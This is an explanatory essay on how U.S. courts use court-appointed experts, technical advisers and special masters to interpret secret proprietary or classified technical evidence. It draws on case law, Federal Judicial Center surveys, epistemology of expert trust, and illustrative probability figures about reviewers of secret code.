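# Court-appointed experts and special masters as interpreters of secret technical evidence

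## The court roles and the kinds of secrecy involved

Courts sometimes have to decide cases that depend on technical material that most people are not allowed to see and few could understand, such as the software in a medical device, a manufacturing process or the design of a radar. The judge or jurors seldom have training in the subject, and the people who have it usually work for one of the parties. An old but uncommon remedy is for the court to bring in a neutral outsider to examine the material and explain it to the judge or jurors.

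In U.S. federal courts, a neutral intermediary can hold one of three positions. A court-appointed expert is a witness whom the judge chooses and every party may question. A technical adviser helps the judge understand the evidence but does not give evidence. A special master carries out a defined task for the judge, such as reviewing large volumes of accounts or documents, and reports back. The choice of position determines who hears the explanation, who may challenge it, and how much of it the losing side sees.

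Courts ordinarily rely on the parties to explain technical evidence. Each side hires experts, and the other side's lawyers cross-examine them. *Judges Cooperating with Scientists* (Hess, 2001) gives the usual defense of this method, which is that it keeps the judge impartial and leaves the parties in control of their own cases. It also cites the classic complaint, made in 1901 by Learned Hand, later a celebrated appeals judge, that a layman who needs experts because he lacks their knowledge cannot choose between two who contradict each other. In 1993, the Supreme Court held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that trial judges must also check that an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the testimony. The judge must therefore become "conversant with the science at issue", according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook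 for federal judges. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected at the time that judges would have to become "amateur scientists". Secrecy makes it harder for judges to assess expert testimony, because scientists outside the case cannot see the material and so cannot correct what the parties' experts say about it.

An invented case helps distinguish the roles. A hospital patient receives ten times the intended dose of a drug from an infusion pump. The patient sues the manufacturer, claiming a fault in the pump's source code, the human-readable instructions from which its program is built. The manufacturer blames the nurse and keeps the code secret from competitors. The two sides' engineers disagree.

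### The inherent power of the court

Courts' authority to appoint outsiders is older than the modern rules. The Supreme Court's *Ex parte Peterson* (1920) is the leading statement of it. The receiver of a coal company sued a customer for $21,014.43 on an account of 298 items, and the customer answered with an account of 402. The trial judge appointed an auditor to examine the books, hear witnesses, separate the disputed items from the undisputed ones and give an opinion on each disputed item. The receiver objected that this took away the right to a jury.

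Justice Brandeis, writing for the majority, disagreed. He wrote that courts have inherent power, at least where no legislation forbids it, to obtain the help they need to perform their duties, including by appointing "persons unconnected with the court". The auditor's report could even go before the jury as prima facie evidence, which is enough to prove a point unless the other side rebuts it. Brandeis thought the jury's role was safe because the parties could still call and cross-examine witnesses as freely as if there were no report. Three justices dissented.

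In *Peterson*, the auditor worked from accounts that both sides had submitted, so either side could show the jury where a figure was wrong. That freedom to rebut made the report compatible with trial by jury. *Peterson* is therefore good authority for appointing a helper, but it gives much weaker support for appointing one whose sources one party cannot read.

### The court-appointed expert

Congress enacted Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. The rule has five clauses and extends to civil cases a scheme that federal criminal courts had used since 1946.

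Under clause (a), a judge may appoint someone at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. The judge may order the parties to explain why no one should be appointed and may ask them to suggest names. The appointee can be someone the parties agree on or someone the judge chooses, but must consent.

Clause (b) contains most of the protections for the parties. The judge must explain the duties to the expert, either in writing or at a conference in which the parties can take part. The expert must tell the parties of any findings. Any party may then depose the expert (question the expert under oath before trial), call the expert to testify, and cross-examine the expert, even if that party called the expert.

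Under clause (c), public funds pay the expert in criminal cases and in suits over compensation for property the government has taken. In other civil cases the parties pay in whatever proportion the judge directs, and the sum later counts among the costs of the suit. The Court had held in *Peterson* that a trial judge could not split the auditor's bill in this way, so the rule gives judges a power they had lacked. Clause (d) lets the judge decide whether the jury learns that the court appointed the expert, and clause (e) lets the parties call their own experts.

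Clause (d) bears on the main worry about court-appointed experts, which is that they acquire an "aura of infallibility" they have not earned. The committee that drafted Rule 706 acknowledged this complaint. It went ahead because it was also troubled by parties who shop for experts and by experts who sell their opinions, and it expected the mere possibility of an appointment to restrain both. Other parts of evidence law also treat the aura as a real danger. According to the National Academies manual, some federal appeals courts warn trial judges against calling any witness an "expert" in front of jurors, in case jurors take the word as a sign of the court's approval. Tennessee goes further. Under the Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706*, a judge generally may not appoint an expert of the judge's own selection on an issue that a jury will try. Federal judges have this power but mostly don't use it.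 Only a fifth of those who answered a survey by Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, had ever appointed an expert.

In the pump case, a court-appointed software engineer would read the code under a confidentiality order, report the findings to both sides, sit for depositions and testify. The manufacturer's lawyers could consult the code while cross-examining the engineer, but the patient's lawyers could do so only if the judge had also given them or their own engineer access to it. Without that access, the rule's equal right to cross-examine would favor the manufacturer.

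Judges have used Rule 706 for a similar purpose. Cecil and Willging found twelve patent or trade secret cases in which a judge had appointed an expert with engineering skills. In one, a company claimed that two employees who left to start a rival firm had taken its proprietary software. The experts typically interpreted the technology for the judge and did not have to resolve disagreements between the parties' witnesses. Almost all the cases were bench trials, which a judge decides without a jury, and the parties had agreed to the appointment. This is the easiest setting for an interpreter, because the only listener is a judge who is used to weighing evidence and nobody objects to the appointment.

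### The technical adviser

No federal rule governs technical advisers. The decision that defines them is the First Circuit's *Reilly v. United States* (1988), which concerned Heather Reilly, who suffered severe brain damage at birth in a naval hospital in 1984. The government admitted liability, and a federal judge in Rhode Island, sitting without a jury, had to estimate the lifetime earnings she lost because she would never work. Economists had testified for both sides, but the judge telephoned around for an economist of his own without telling the lawyers. One professor he called had already discussed the case with the family's lawyer and withdrew for that reason. The government learned of the search when one of its lawyers happened to call the same professor.

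The judge explained at a meeting in chambers that he planned to appoint an economist to advise him. The government did not object, ask who the economist would be, request the instructions or the advice in writing, or seek to question him. The judge appointed Arthur Mead of the University of Rhode Island, held two short conferences with him, and awarded about $11 million, including $1.1 million for lost earning capacity. The government challenged the appointment only after the award.

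The trial judge defended himself at length in the District Court's opinion in *Reilly v. United States* (1988). He described an adviser as a "specialized law clerk" who follows the evidence and then counsels the judge in camera (in private), though the judge remains free to ignore all of the advice. He listed five functions: translating technical language, setting out where the parties' experts disagree, relating the disagreement to the wider principles of the field, giving an opinion on the technical facts, and sometimes running experiments.

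The First Circuit upheld the appointment. It reasoned that Rule 706 refers throughout to "expert witnesses" and that an adviser who does not testify is not a witness, so the rights to findings, deposition and cross-examination do not apply. An adviser may not supply evidence or take over the judge's decision. For later cases, the court recommended that judges give the parties the adviser's name in advance and hear objections of bias or inexperience, set out the task in writing or on the record, and obtain a sworn statement at the end that the adviser kept to the task. In 2002 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, drew up its own safeguards. According to a summary by the law firm K&L Gates (2016), judges should guard against information from outside the trial record and make explicit, perhaps in a report, what the adviser taught them. The Ninth Circuit adopted a nearly identical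 list in 2004.

These safeguards may offer little protection. In *Reilly*, the trial judge followed hardly any of them, yet the appeals court upheld the appointment, largely because the government had objected too late. The court did reverse part of the judgment, but on grounds unrelated to the adviser. Hess points out that appeals courts review such appointments only for abuse of discretion, a lenient standard, and argues for a binding rule modeled on Rule 706. Secret material adds another difficulty. Mead explained testimony that both sides had heard in open court. If an adviser in the pump case read source code that the patient's side had never seen and described it to the judge in chambers, the adviser would be introducing the outside information that the Federal Circuit warned against. The code would first have to enter the record, under seal if necessary, and someone on the patient's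 side would have to read it. An adviser exposes a secret to fewer people than the other court roles do, so fewer people can catch a mistake.

### The special master

Besides explaining evidence, special masters can hold hearings, rule on disputes over documents and recommend findings. This brings them closer to the judge's own work, so the law has long restricted their appointment. The federal equity rules of 1912 required an "exceptional condition" before a judge could send a case to a master, according to the Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals, the masters' professional association, and Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure later adopted the phrase.

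The Supreme Court set a demanding test for referring cases to a master in *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957). A trial judge with a crowded calendar had referred two complicated antitrust cases to a master for trial. The Court held that neither congestion, complexity, nor the prospect of a long trial was exceptional enough to justify this. It considered complexity a reason for an experienced judge to hear the case. But judges usually want help with technical evidence because it is difficult, and an early edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* called it unclear whether highly technical evidence alone could justify a master. Judges still found uses for masters before and after trial, in managing documents and supervising compliance with orders.

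In 2003 the rule caught up with them. The Civil Rules Advisory Committee described its new Rule 53 as "completely rewritten". The title became plain "master", a change that Saferight and Dzialo (2023), in *Navigating the Use of Masters*, connect with the spread of the work beyond trials, though "special master" survives in common use. Under the current Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may appoint a master for three purposes, unless a statute provides otherwise:

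- to perform duties to which the parties consent;
- to hold trial proceedings and make or recommend findings on issues that the judge will decide without a jury, if there is an exceptional condition, an accounting to perform or a difficult computation of damages;
- to deal with matters before or after trial that no available judge of the district can handle effectively and in time.

The old test still applies to trials, and a milder one applies to matters before and after trial. The drafters also deleted the rule's statement that references to masters "shall be the exception and not the rule", according to a memorandum from the Colorado Judicial Branch. The Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals interprets the revision as ending the view that masters are disfavored. But the academy's members earn their living from appointments, and the retained test for trials suggests a narrower reading.

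The rule on whether a master's findings may reach a jury has changed since *Peterson*. Under the older version of Rule 53, a master's findings in a jury case went to the jurors as evidence. The 2003 version ended this unless the parties consent or a statute allows it. The academy reports that courts still claim an inherent power to appoint masters beyond Rule 53, but Brandeis had limited that power to cases where there was no legislation to the contrary. A judge who put a master's report before a jury today over a party's objection would have weak legal support.

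In the pump case, the judge might appoint a master before trial to review the manufacturer's code and engineering records, decide which parts bear on the dosing fault, and rule on who may inspect them. If there were no jury and the conditions for a trial master held, the master could also recommend a finding on whether the code was defective. The parties would receive the report and could object, and the judge would decide contested findings afresh. The parties would have no right to call the master as a witness. Some judges told Cecil and Willging that they had chosen a Rule 706 expert over a master so that the accountant they appointed could testify and be cross-examined.

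| | Court-appointed expert | Technical adviser | Special master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Rule 706 | Inherent power | Rule 53, sometimes inherent power |
| Who hears the explanation | The judge, and the jury if there is one | The judge alone | The judge; a jury only by consent or under a statute |
| Who may question the intermediary | Every party, in deposition and at trial | The judge; the parties only with the judge's permission | The parties may argue to the master and object to the report, but have no general right to cross-examine |
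| Power to recommend an outcome | Gives an opinion on the technical issue, as evidence | May give the judge a private opinion; makes no findings | May recommend findings and, within the appointment, issue orders |
| What the parties see | Findings and testimony | What the judge puts on record | The appointing order and, normally, the report |

Both rules remained unchanged in December 2026. The last amendment to Rule 706, a restyling meant to leave its substance unchanged, took effect in 2011. The Supreme Court (2026) amended only one evidence rule effective December 1, 2026, which was Rule 801 on hearsay. Rule 53 is not among the December 2025 civil amendments listed by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan (2025). Neither rule is among the changes that the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) recommended in September 2026, or among the proposals open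 for comment since August, which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa (2026) listed. The closest proposal to a relevant reform is Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) had out for comment in December 2025, but the September 2026 recommendations did not include it.

### Proprietary and classified material

The three roles work differently depending on who controls access to the secret. Proprietary material, such as the pump's source code, is information that a company keeps secret for commercial reasons. The company normally controls access, but it has no absolute right to withhold the material from a lawsuit. A federal judge can order it to hand over the code and can limit the harm with a protective order, for example by allowing only named lawyers and engineers to inspect the code on a computer without an internet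 connection. A company that refuses risks penalties as severe as losing the case. The judge therefore decides how far the neutral intermediary replaces, rather than supplements, inspection by the other side.

Classified material is information that a government restricts by law because disclosure could harm national security. The executive branch decides who may read it, and in civil cases it can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out altogether. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces the privilege's modern form to *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians died when a military aircraft testing secret electronic equipment crashed, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge. The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force and set the procedure that still applies.

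Only the government, not a private contractor, can claim or waive the state secrets privilege. The head of the responsible department must make the claim in writing after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose matters that must stay secret for national security. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge examines the claim. The judge may examine the documents in camera, but should not insist on doing so if the claim can be settled without it. Once the judge upholds the claim, the privilege is absolute, however much the other side needs the evidence.

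Some courts then let the case continue without the privileged evidence, while others dismiss the case. *Totten v. United States* (1876) established a separate doctrine that requires courts to dismiss a suit whose very subject is a state secret. In 2011, the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a contract dispute over stealth technology and left both the government and the contractor without a remedy. In 2022, it upheld the government's privilege claims in two more cases.

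The aftermath of *Reynolds* shows why an independent reader might be useful. Decades later, Elsea and Liu relate, the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified accident report on the internet. She and others sued, alleging that the report contained nothing about secret equipment and that the government had deceived the Court. A district court dismissed their suit, partly because the report might reasonably have revealed something about Air Force engineering. Whether the original claim was sound remains contested, but the justices accepted it without reading the report. An expert with a security clearance could have read it for them, but only with the consent of the executive, which was claiming the secret. Judges have occasionally looked for such a reader, in cases involving the *Washington Post* and AT&T.

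Even a careful summary of a classified file can be risky. Some courts accept the mosaic theory, which holds that harmless-looking fragments can reveal a secret when someone combines them, and that judges are badly placed to tell which fragments are safe. An intermediary who explains a file without quoting it still discloses fragments. With source code, the comparable risk is commercial, and a judge can weigh it against the patient's need to know.

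The same problem can arise outside court. A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study a public question and decide it or give advice. Suppose such a panel had to judge whether a new system from a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI systems, was safe enough to release. Much of the evidence would be the developer's proprietary material, and some might be classified. The panel would resemble a jury more than a judge, and of the three court roles, only the court-appointed expert regularly speaks to a jury. But the panel would have no opposing parties with the right to cross-examine and no judge who could order a company to open its files, and the expert's role in a lawsuit depends on both.

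## Why a neutral intermediary might help or mislead

Arguments for neutral experts usually start from Learned Hand's complaint in the *Harvard Law Review* that laypeople cannot choose between experts who contradict each other. His article also proposed a remedy.

### The argument for neutrality

In Hand's account, early courts could either pick jurors who already knew the trade in question or call in skilled people whose opinion the court could adopt or ignore. Letting each party bring its own skilled witnesses came much later, and Hand called it "an anomaly fertile of much practical inconvenience". Hand proposed that a single expert or a board of experts, whom neither side had called, tell the jury the general truths of the field that bore on the case. The jurors would then apply those truths to the facts.

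Hand's remedy fits secret evidence less well because other engineers could correct his expert on the general truths of their field, but could not correct an expert's description of the infusion pump's secret code.

Saks (2023) calls it "more of an illusion than a solution" for jurors to fall back on deciding which expert seems more believable. The experts are also unrepresentative of their profession, because lawyers choose them for the opinion they are likely to give. A Victorian judge quoted in *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution* complained that each side therefore supplies "an exceptional opinion". Christopher Robertson's *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (2014) cites a study of doctors who often testified about brain injuries at birth, in which only 21 percent came close to dividing their work evenly between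 patients and defendants. Hearing one expert from each side does not fix this, because it overstates the minority view. Even if 95 engineers in 100 would find the pump's code sound, the jury hears one expert for each view.

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for scientific judgment, later known as the science court, that would apply the courtroom idea of a neutral tribunal to public policy. In 1976 a task force he led for a presidential advisory group published a procedure for it. The court would consider only the factual questions in a dispute, such as whether a food additive causes cancer. As in an ordinary trial, each side would present evidence and question the other side's, through a case manager. Scientists with no stake in the dispute would preside in place of a lay judge and publish a statement of what was known and what remained uncertain, without recommending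 a policy.

The plan stalled, and the federal government never held the trial run. Physics Today (1976) reported in May that the task force had chosen neither an issue nor a timetable, and was still undecided about how to mix written and oral argument. Critics objected that facts and values do not separate cleanly in such disputes, and that whoever framed the question would shape the answer. They also feared that an official verdict would give disputed science more authority than it deserved. In 1977 the governor of Minnesota offered a science court to settle a fight over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides could not agree on its terms.

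The pump raises the same difficulty about values. An engineer can estimate how often the code will deliver the wrong dose, but the jury must decide whether one overdose in ten million makes the pump defective. An engineer who reports only "no serious fault" has made that decision for them. When the code is secret, the jurors may not notice, because they never see the estimate behind the word "serious".

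### The argument against it

Ellen Deason's 1998 article on court-appointed expert witnesses is subtitled "Scientific Positivism Meets Bias and Deference". Positivism here means, roughly, the belief that scientific facts are unaffected by the people who produce them. If that belief is wrong, an appointed expert has a point of view like anyone else, and people who assume the expert is neutral are less likely to look for it.

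An expert can be biased without being paid by either party. An opinion in *Scott v. Spanjer Bros*, an injury case, pointed out that medicine and other sciences contain opposing schools of thought. When the parties choose the experts, each school usually gets a hearing. A judge unaware of the division may appoint a committed member of one school, whose views then carry the "accolade" of the appointment. Keith Findley, a law professor, writes in the University of Wisconsin's *Is an adversarial justice system compatible with good science?* that court-appointed experts can reduce the bias of the adversarial process, but that it is dangerous to assume they reflect "true neutrality or truth in science". Courts have also appointed two experts who then disagreed with each other.

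Opponents of Rule 706 told Congress in 1973 that jurors would see a court's expert as "anointed, not appointed". *Counsel Courts Keep* (Hartman and Krevans, 2013) reports that a losing party revived the phrase in a 2009 patent appeal. The Federal Circuit replied that Congress had already rejected this policy argument, though it admitted that telling a jury about an expert's neutral status troubled it "to some extent". The trial judge had told the jurors not to give the expert's opinion greater inherent weight because the expert was independent. Jurors can follow that instruction if they can compare the opinion with something else, such as a rival expert's reading of the same material, but they have little to judge it by if nobody else has read that material.

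The usual safeguard against both dangers is cross-examination. An opposing party has a motive to find mistakes, and its own expert can tell the lawyer where to look. The D.C. Circuit relied on this reasoning in 1998, in the government's suit over Microsoft's requirement that companies licensing its operating system also license its web browser. The trial judge had referred the case to a special master, and the government defended the referral partly by arguing that the software was complex. The appeals court cancelled the referral, writing that for deep technical questions a Rule 706 expert was "a far more apt way of drawing on expert resources", because both sides could cross-examine the expert.

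Neutrality protects against errors that come from loyalty to a client, but not against those that come from haste, a wrong assumption or ignorance of how people use a machine. Suppose the neutral engineer in the pump case tests the dosing routine by entering numbers at an ordinary pace and finds no fault. The patient's lawyer knows from the nurse's statement that the nurse mistyped the dose and corrected it within a second, so the lawyer asks whether the engineer tested fast corrections, and the engineer had not. Nothing in the code would have prompted that question, and if the engineer had reported to the judge in private, the lawyer would have had no chance to ask it.

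Hess reports a related criticism of European systems in which judges lead the investigation. When everyone works together to find the truth and nobody has to make the best case for one side, the examination may be less rigorous, and a judge who gets involved early may form an opinion that later evidence cannot change. A neutral intermediary who works alone with secret material runs both risks. But the criticism is a better argument for cross-examining a neutral expert, which Rule 706 allows, than for relying only on the parties' own witnesses.

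### How a layperson can rationally trust an expert

The legal dispute reflects a philosophical one about whether a person who cannot judge a technical claim can have good reason to believe one expert over another, or can only guess.

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), Brewer argues that judges and jurors mostly lack the understanding of science's aims and methods that they need to choose between competing scientific experts on good grounds. He imagines a dozen non-mathematicians deciding whether Andrew Wiles really proved Fermat's Last Theorem after hearing two groups of mathematicians disagree about it. Few people would trust the result, and Brewer thinks trials with competing scientific experts come disturbingly close to this. Judges and jurors rely on credentials, reputation and demeanor, which makes their choice of expert "epistemically arbitrary", meaning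 that it has no proper connection to which expert is right. Brewer also argues that the rule of law includes a norm of "intellectual due process", which forbids arbitrary reasoning about facts, so a verdict that depends on such a choice is often legally unjustified too.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is less pessimistic. He concedes that novices cannot use their own opinions about the subject to judge an expert, and that they usually lack the expert's reasons. But a novice can have reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. Someone whose eyes are closed may believe a bystander's description of passing cars, but should stop believing it after looking up and seeing that the bystander is blindfolded. Knowledge about the speaker can settle a matter that the listener cannot check directly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about experts that a novice might use, and secrecy affects each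 differently.

Much of what experts say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check it. A novice can still notice whether each expert answers the other's points. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice may infer that the first knows more. Goldman treats this as a delicate sign, since a well-coached witness can imitate it. The sign fails altogether when secrecy lets only one expert read the evidence. A weak report can then look strong, because a juror cannot tell whether the other side's silence means that it has no answer or that it has not seen the code.

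**Agreement from other experts.** Goldman shows with probabilities why a head count can mislead. Let H be the claim that the pump's code is sound, and suppose that an expert X asserts it. The listener should multiply the odds on H by this ratio:

P(X asserts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, if H is false)

If an expert Y then agrees, the listener should multiply the odds again, by:

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

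If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" and gives the example of a guru's disciples. An engineer who endorses a report on secret code after reading only the report is also close to being a reflector. The engineer may notice a slip in the reasoning but cannot detect a fault in the code that the report missed.

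Of the ways to check an expert, secrecy weakens appraisals by other experts, including credentials, the least. Anyone can find out where an engineer trained and what colleagues think of the engineer's published work. But those colleagues cannot assess the engineer's review of secret code, so credentials show only that the engineer could have done the review well. When the material is classified, the government's security clearance decisions also limit who can review it.

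**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Novices can often learn who paid an expert, and a court appointment gives them less reason to suspect bias from payment. Secrecy adds a less visible interest, because a reviewer who hopes to see the owner's material again, or who needs a clearance to keep working, has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants access. Goldman also warns that if a whole profession shares a bias, even its members' independent opinions will mislead.

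Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise a novice can have. Most people cannot now judge a prediction that an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check it. An astronomer whose predictions are repeatedly right has shown expertise to people who know no astronomy. This method works only if outsiders eventually learn the right answers. Courts may seal reports on secret code, and the accident report in *Reynolds* stayed out of public view for decades. Failures in use would expose some mistakes, as when a pump that a reviewer had cleared gives more overdoses. Outsiders would rarely learn of false alarms, because the owner would change the code or settle the case. Testing reviewers on programs with deliberately planted faults would supply part of the missing record. Robertson notes that fingerprint examiners could be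 tested on known cases in the same way, but that the profession has largely refused.

Secrecy thus does the most damage to debate, independent agreement and track records, leaving a layperson to judge the expert mainly by credentials and known interests. Brewer considers credentials too weak to justify a choice between experts. With a single neutral expert, jurors don't have to choose, but they still have to decide whether to believe that expert, and they have less evidence to go on than in an open case.

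Not everyone accepts Goldman's more hopeful view, even for open cases. *No Need to Toss a Coin* examines later attempts to answer the skeptics, who hold that laypeople lack the basic capacity to judge between conflicting experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling the technical question themselves, but recommends giving up the search for his kind of solution. Goldman himself called his conclusion "decidedly mixed" and ended by asking what kinds of "communicational intermediaries" could give novices something better than blind trust.

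### Experts who do not know who is paying

One proposal keeps the parties in charge and tries to remove the bias. Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, borrowed the idea from medical trials in which neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the real drug. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, a guide for trial lawyers, describes the steps:

1. A lawyer for either side goes to an outside agency, specifies the qualifications needed and hands over a file of the facts.
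2. The agency picks a suitable expert and passes on the file without revealing which side sent it. Robertson suggests a random choice from a list of competent people.
3. The expert writes a report, which fixes the opinion before the expert learns who asked for it.
4. The lawyer decides whether to use the report. If it is unfavorable, the lawyer may keep it private and settle, or hire an ordinary expert instead.

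A litigant could try to cheat by commissioning blind reports until one favored its side. To address this, Robertson proposes a conditional disclosure rule, under which a party that uses one blind opinion must reveal every other blind opinion it obtained on the same question. The economist and law professor Jonah Gelbach objected that some litigants might still find a second attempt worthwhile, but he and Robertson agree that the jury would not be misled, because it would see all the results.

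Robertson also claims that his scheme has an advantage over a single court-appointed expert. If that expert is wrong, the jury may hear nothing to suggest it. Under the scheme, both sides can seek a blind opinion, and if each gets a favorable one, the jury can see from the conflict that the question is open. Robertson gives the example of experts who err 5 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong in only one case in 400. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum tested whether mock jurors find blind experts more persuasive, not whether such experts are more accurate.

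Blinding works less well when only one side holds the secret evidence. The expert may guess who the client is from the file, since a complete copy of the pump's code could only have come from the manufacturer. A confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer, or a visit to its offices to read the code, would give the same clue. The patient's lawyer has no code to send and so could not commission a comparable report.

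A court could partly fix this by ordering the manufacturer to deposit the code with the agency, which would give every expert the same file, whichever side had asked. The expert would know that the code came from the manufacturer but not who was paying. For classified material, this arrangement would need the government's consent, so in a case against the government the expert would know that one party had approved the access.

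The harder problem is that the file may omit relevant evidence. The Civil Jury Project's procedure has the expert confirm that the file contains all the necessary information, but an expert who has seen only the file may not know what is missing. Blinding hides the client's identity from the expert, but the client can still choose the evidence, and when the material is secret, nobody on the other side can supply what was left out.

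### What a clean report is worth

Some invented figures illustrate how much selection can matter. Suppose that 10 percent of secret programs of a certain type contain a serious fault, and that a neutral reviewer catches 80 percent of these faults but raises a false alarm on 10 percent of sound programs.

Among 1,000 of these programs, 100 faulty and 900 sound, the reviewer would miss 20 of the faulty ones and correctly clear 810 of the sound ones. Of the 830 programs with a clean report, 20 would be faulty. That is about 2.4 percent, or about a quarter of the 10 percent rate among all the programs.

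If the owner chooses what the reviewer sees, detection might fall to 40 percent. The reviewer would then miss 60 faulty programs and still clear 810 sound ones, so a program with a clean report would have about a 6.9 percent chance of being faulty. The reviewer is as honest and skilled as before, and the report may use the same words. A juror who assumes that the reviewer saw everything will put the risk at 2.4 percent, when it is nearly three times as high. This can happen without the owner intending it, as when a manufacturer sincerely thinks that only the dosing routine matters and leaves out the code that reads the keypad.

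A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two make their mistakes independently. Each misses a fifth of the faults, so both miss only 4 of the 100, and both clear 729 of the 900 sound programs. The risk falls to about 0.5 percent. If their errors are wholly shared, because they use the same test or because one relies on the other's work, the second reviewer is again what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, and the risk stays at 2.4 percent after a second clean report.

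Adding reviewers helps little if they all see only the evidence the owner selected. Suppose that detection fell to 40 percent because, in 57 of the 100 faulty programs, the owner's selection contains no trace of the fault. Reviewers then treat those programs as they treat sound ones. A second reviewer who works independently on the same selection lowers the risk only from 6.9 to 6.2 percent. Further reviewers could never bring it much below 6 percent, because none of them can find what the owner left out, and one reviewer with full access does better than any number of them.

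| Who reviews, and what they see | Faulty programs cleared (of 100) | Sound programs cleared (of 900) | Chance that a cleared program is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, everything | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| One reviewer, the owner's selection | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |
| Two reviewers, everything, independent errors | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |
| Two reviewers, everything, wholly shared errors | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
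| Two independent reviewers, the same owner's selection | 48 | 729 | 6.2% |

The same figures show that the owner also has a reason to want cross-examination. With full access, a single reviewer flags 80 faulty programs and 90 sound ones, so more than half of the flagged programs are sound. An owner that could not question the reviewer would lose some cases it deserved to win.

Real error rates for reviewers of secret material are mostly unknown, and the size of these effects depends on them. Still, the calculation suggests that before paying for a second opinion, a court should ask that the reviewer, not the owner, decide what to examine, and that the report list anything the reviewer requested and did not get. A second reviewer is most useful when they choose their own material and tests and reach a conclusion before reading the first report.

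## What federal studies of appointed experts found

The fullest evidence on how court-appointed experts work comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. In 1993 it published a study of individual appointments, and in 2001 it published a study of two panels of scientists. Together they cover how often judges appoint experts, what the experts may see in private, and how closely decisions follow their advice. Neither study dealt with classified files, and the 1993 study relies on what judges remembered.

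### How often judges appoint an expert

The 1993 study began when a member of the Center's board asked why judges so rarely used Rule 706. Cecil and Willging sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal district judges, and 431 replied. Of these, 86 had appointed an expert, and just over half of those 86 had done so only once. The judges gave their number of appointments as a range, and the researchers used the middle of each range to estimate a total of about 225. In January 1988, when the survey was done, a computer search of published opinions found only 47 cases in which a judge had appointed an expert under the rule or discussed doing so at length. Published opinions therefore miss most appointments, partly because a case that settles after the expert has reported seldom produces a published opinion.

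The researchers then interviewed 68 of the judges who had appointed experts, for about half an hour each. Almost two-thirds of the appointments these judges described went to doctors in injury cases, engineers in patent and trade secret cases, or accountants in commercial cases.

Opposition in principle does not explain why judges appointed so few experts. Of the 385 judges who answered the question, 87 percent thought an appointed expert could help in at least some kinds of case, most often naming patent cases. But few patent cases reach trial. Of the 9,263 federal civil cases that ended during or after trial in the year to June 1990, only 96 concerned patents.

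The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Fifty called an appointment an extraordinary step for unusual cases, and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system. One said that if a lawyer fails to explain the basis for a case, "that's his problem". Fewer judges mentioned practical obstacles: 14 cited the difficulty of finding someone neutral, 14 cited payment, 13 cited failing to notice early enough that they needed help, and 11 cited unfamiliarity with the procedure.

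Realizing too late that a case needs an expert does more harm in a jury trial than in a bench trial. A judge can pause a bench trial for weeks while an expert reads the evidence, but cannot easily send a jury home for that long. Twenty-one judges had appointed an expert just before or during a bench trial, and only one had done so in a jury trial. Secret material would probably lengthen the pause, because the expert would first need permission to see it.

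Paying the experts also caused trouble. Usually each side paid half and the loser later reimbursed the winner. One judge called it "a bitter pill" to pay for testimony that damages one's own case. Some parties refused, and in several cases the judge had to issue an injunction to get the expert paid. Judges were very reluctant to make the richer side pay everything, so a patient who couldn't afford to hire an engineer might not get one from the court either.

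Only 6 of 66 judges in the study reported difficulty finding a neutral expert, but selection was often casual. In 41 of the 66 appointments, the judge chose the expert without suggestions from the parties, using personal or professional contacts in 29 of those. A few judges appointed friends or former law clerks. The count of 6 also leaves out judges who searched and gave up. One of them found that every expert in the field had ties to government or industry, the two sides in the dispute. That problem is likely to be common with secret technology, because many of the people who understand it will have worked for its owner.

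*Questions from the Bench and Independent Experts* (Jurs 2012) reports two surveys from the late 1990s that found much the same reluctance. In a 1998 survey by Carol Krafka and colleagues, 74 percent of federal judges said they would not appoint an expert under Rule 706, 16 percent would do so only for complex testimony, and 10 percent more generally. In a 1999 survey of state judges by Shirley Dobbin and colleagues, 57 percent said they would never appoint one. Both surveys asked about judges' practices and did not count appointments. Cecil, quoted in CancerNetwork's *Judges urged appoint their own expert witnesses*, described appointments as rare but increasing somewhat, and gave no number.

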